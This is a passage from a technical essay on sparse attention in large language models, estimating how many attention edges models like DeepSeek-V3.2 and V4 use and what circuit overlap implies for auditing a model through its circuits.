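These results show that large models can work well with a small percentage of their attention edges, but the remaining edges can still be hard for a person to inspect. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens per query, or about 1,500 words. A person explaining one prediction would have to consider that much text for one query in one layer, and the selection changes with the next query. Over a text of 131,072 tokens, each head still has about 266 million open edges. The Llama model that Draye and colleagues retrained with gates kept about 16 keys per query, which is closer to what a person could inspect.

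The limit also barely restricts where information can come from. If a query attends to 2,048 tokens, and each of those attended to 2,048 tokens in the previous layer, there are about 4.2 million two-step routes. The text has only 131,072 tokens, so two layers could in principle connect the query to all of them. In practice the selections overlap, which reduces how many tokens two layers can reach, but the model has many more layers.

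In newer designs, an edge can lead to a group of tokens instead of a single token. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compress groups of tokens into single entries before applying attention. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the smaller model select up to 512 entries per query, and another 20 attend to a copy of the text compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens, those 20 layers attend to all of the roughly 7,800 compressed entries. The model uses few edges compared with ordinary attention, but every part of the text can still contribute through some of them.

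*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a revised form of the selective design in 38 of its 40 layers. Tan and colleagues explain that some layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones. This saves memory and could make the routes easier to follow from layer to layer, but each reused entry still summarises several tokens.

### From one task to the whole model

Even if every task needs few edges, the model as a whole may need most of them. Suppose a model has 10,000 component edges and performs 100 tasks, each with a circuit of 100 edges, or 1 percent. The number of edges that at least one task uses depends on how much the circuits overlap:

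| Overlap between the 100 circuits | Edges in use | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits are identical | 100 | 1% |
| 80 edges in common, 20 unique to each task | 2,080 | 20.8% |
| Each circuit is a random set | about 6,340 | 63.4% |
| No edge in common | 10,000 | 100% |

The random case follows from the chance that all 100 circuits miss a given edge, which is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6 percent. The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because any two circuits there share 80 percent of their edges, yet the tasks together use almost 21 times as many edges as any single task.

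The share of the text selected also grows when several queries are counted together. In Hu and colleagues' 7B model, with 64,000 tokens of context, each query picked 32 of 1,032 available chunks of text (3.1 percent), but 16 neighbouring queries together picked 102 (9.9 percent). That total could have ranged from 32, if all 16 queries had picked the same chunks, to 512, if none of their choices had overlapped. Neighbouring queries should overlap more than most, so 16 queries from different parts of the text would probably cover a larger share.

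The retrained OLMo-7B uses 0.44 percent of its attention edges on a typical text, but which edges it uses varies from text to text. Average density therefore doesn't measure how much of a model is dispensable. Showing that the model as a whole is sparse would require finding one small set of edges that works for everything it does. Weight-sparse models come closer to this because their zero weights are zero for every input.

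### What an audit through circuits can cover

Someone who audits a model through its circuits wants to know whether it contains a computation that could cause harm. Understanding one circuit can help explain how the model does the task used to find it, but not what the edges outside the circuit do, and those may be essential for other tasks. If an auditor understood 50 of a model's 100 circuits, all the same size, they would have covered every edge in use if the circuits were identical, but only half if the circuits shared no edges. The auditor can't tell which case applies without studying more tasks, and a harmful behaviour may appear only on prompts that nobody thought to test.

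One way to estimate how much computation the known circuits leave out is to ablate every edge outside them and measure the model's performance on a wide range of text. A large drop would show that important computation happens outside those circuits, although the ablation itself could cause some of the damage. If the drop is small, the circuits probably cover common behaviour, but they could still miss rare behaviour, which hardly affects an average.

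Removing a harmful circuit is also risky when tasks share components. In Qwen2.5-7B, Feldhus and colleagues set to zero the ten components that several judging tasks had in common, and accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78 to 48 percent. Removing ten random components of the same kinds lowered accuracy further, to about 20 percent, so the circuit was fairly specific to judging, but the model still lost much of an ability that the auditor would want to keep.

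In DeepSeek-V3.2, if a layer didn't select a token for a query, an auditor can be sure that the query didn't read that token's value in that layer. The token could still have influenced the query through another token or an earlier layer. The guarantee is weaker in DeepSeek-V4 because some of its layers read the whole text in compressed form.
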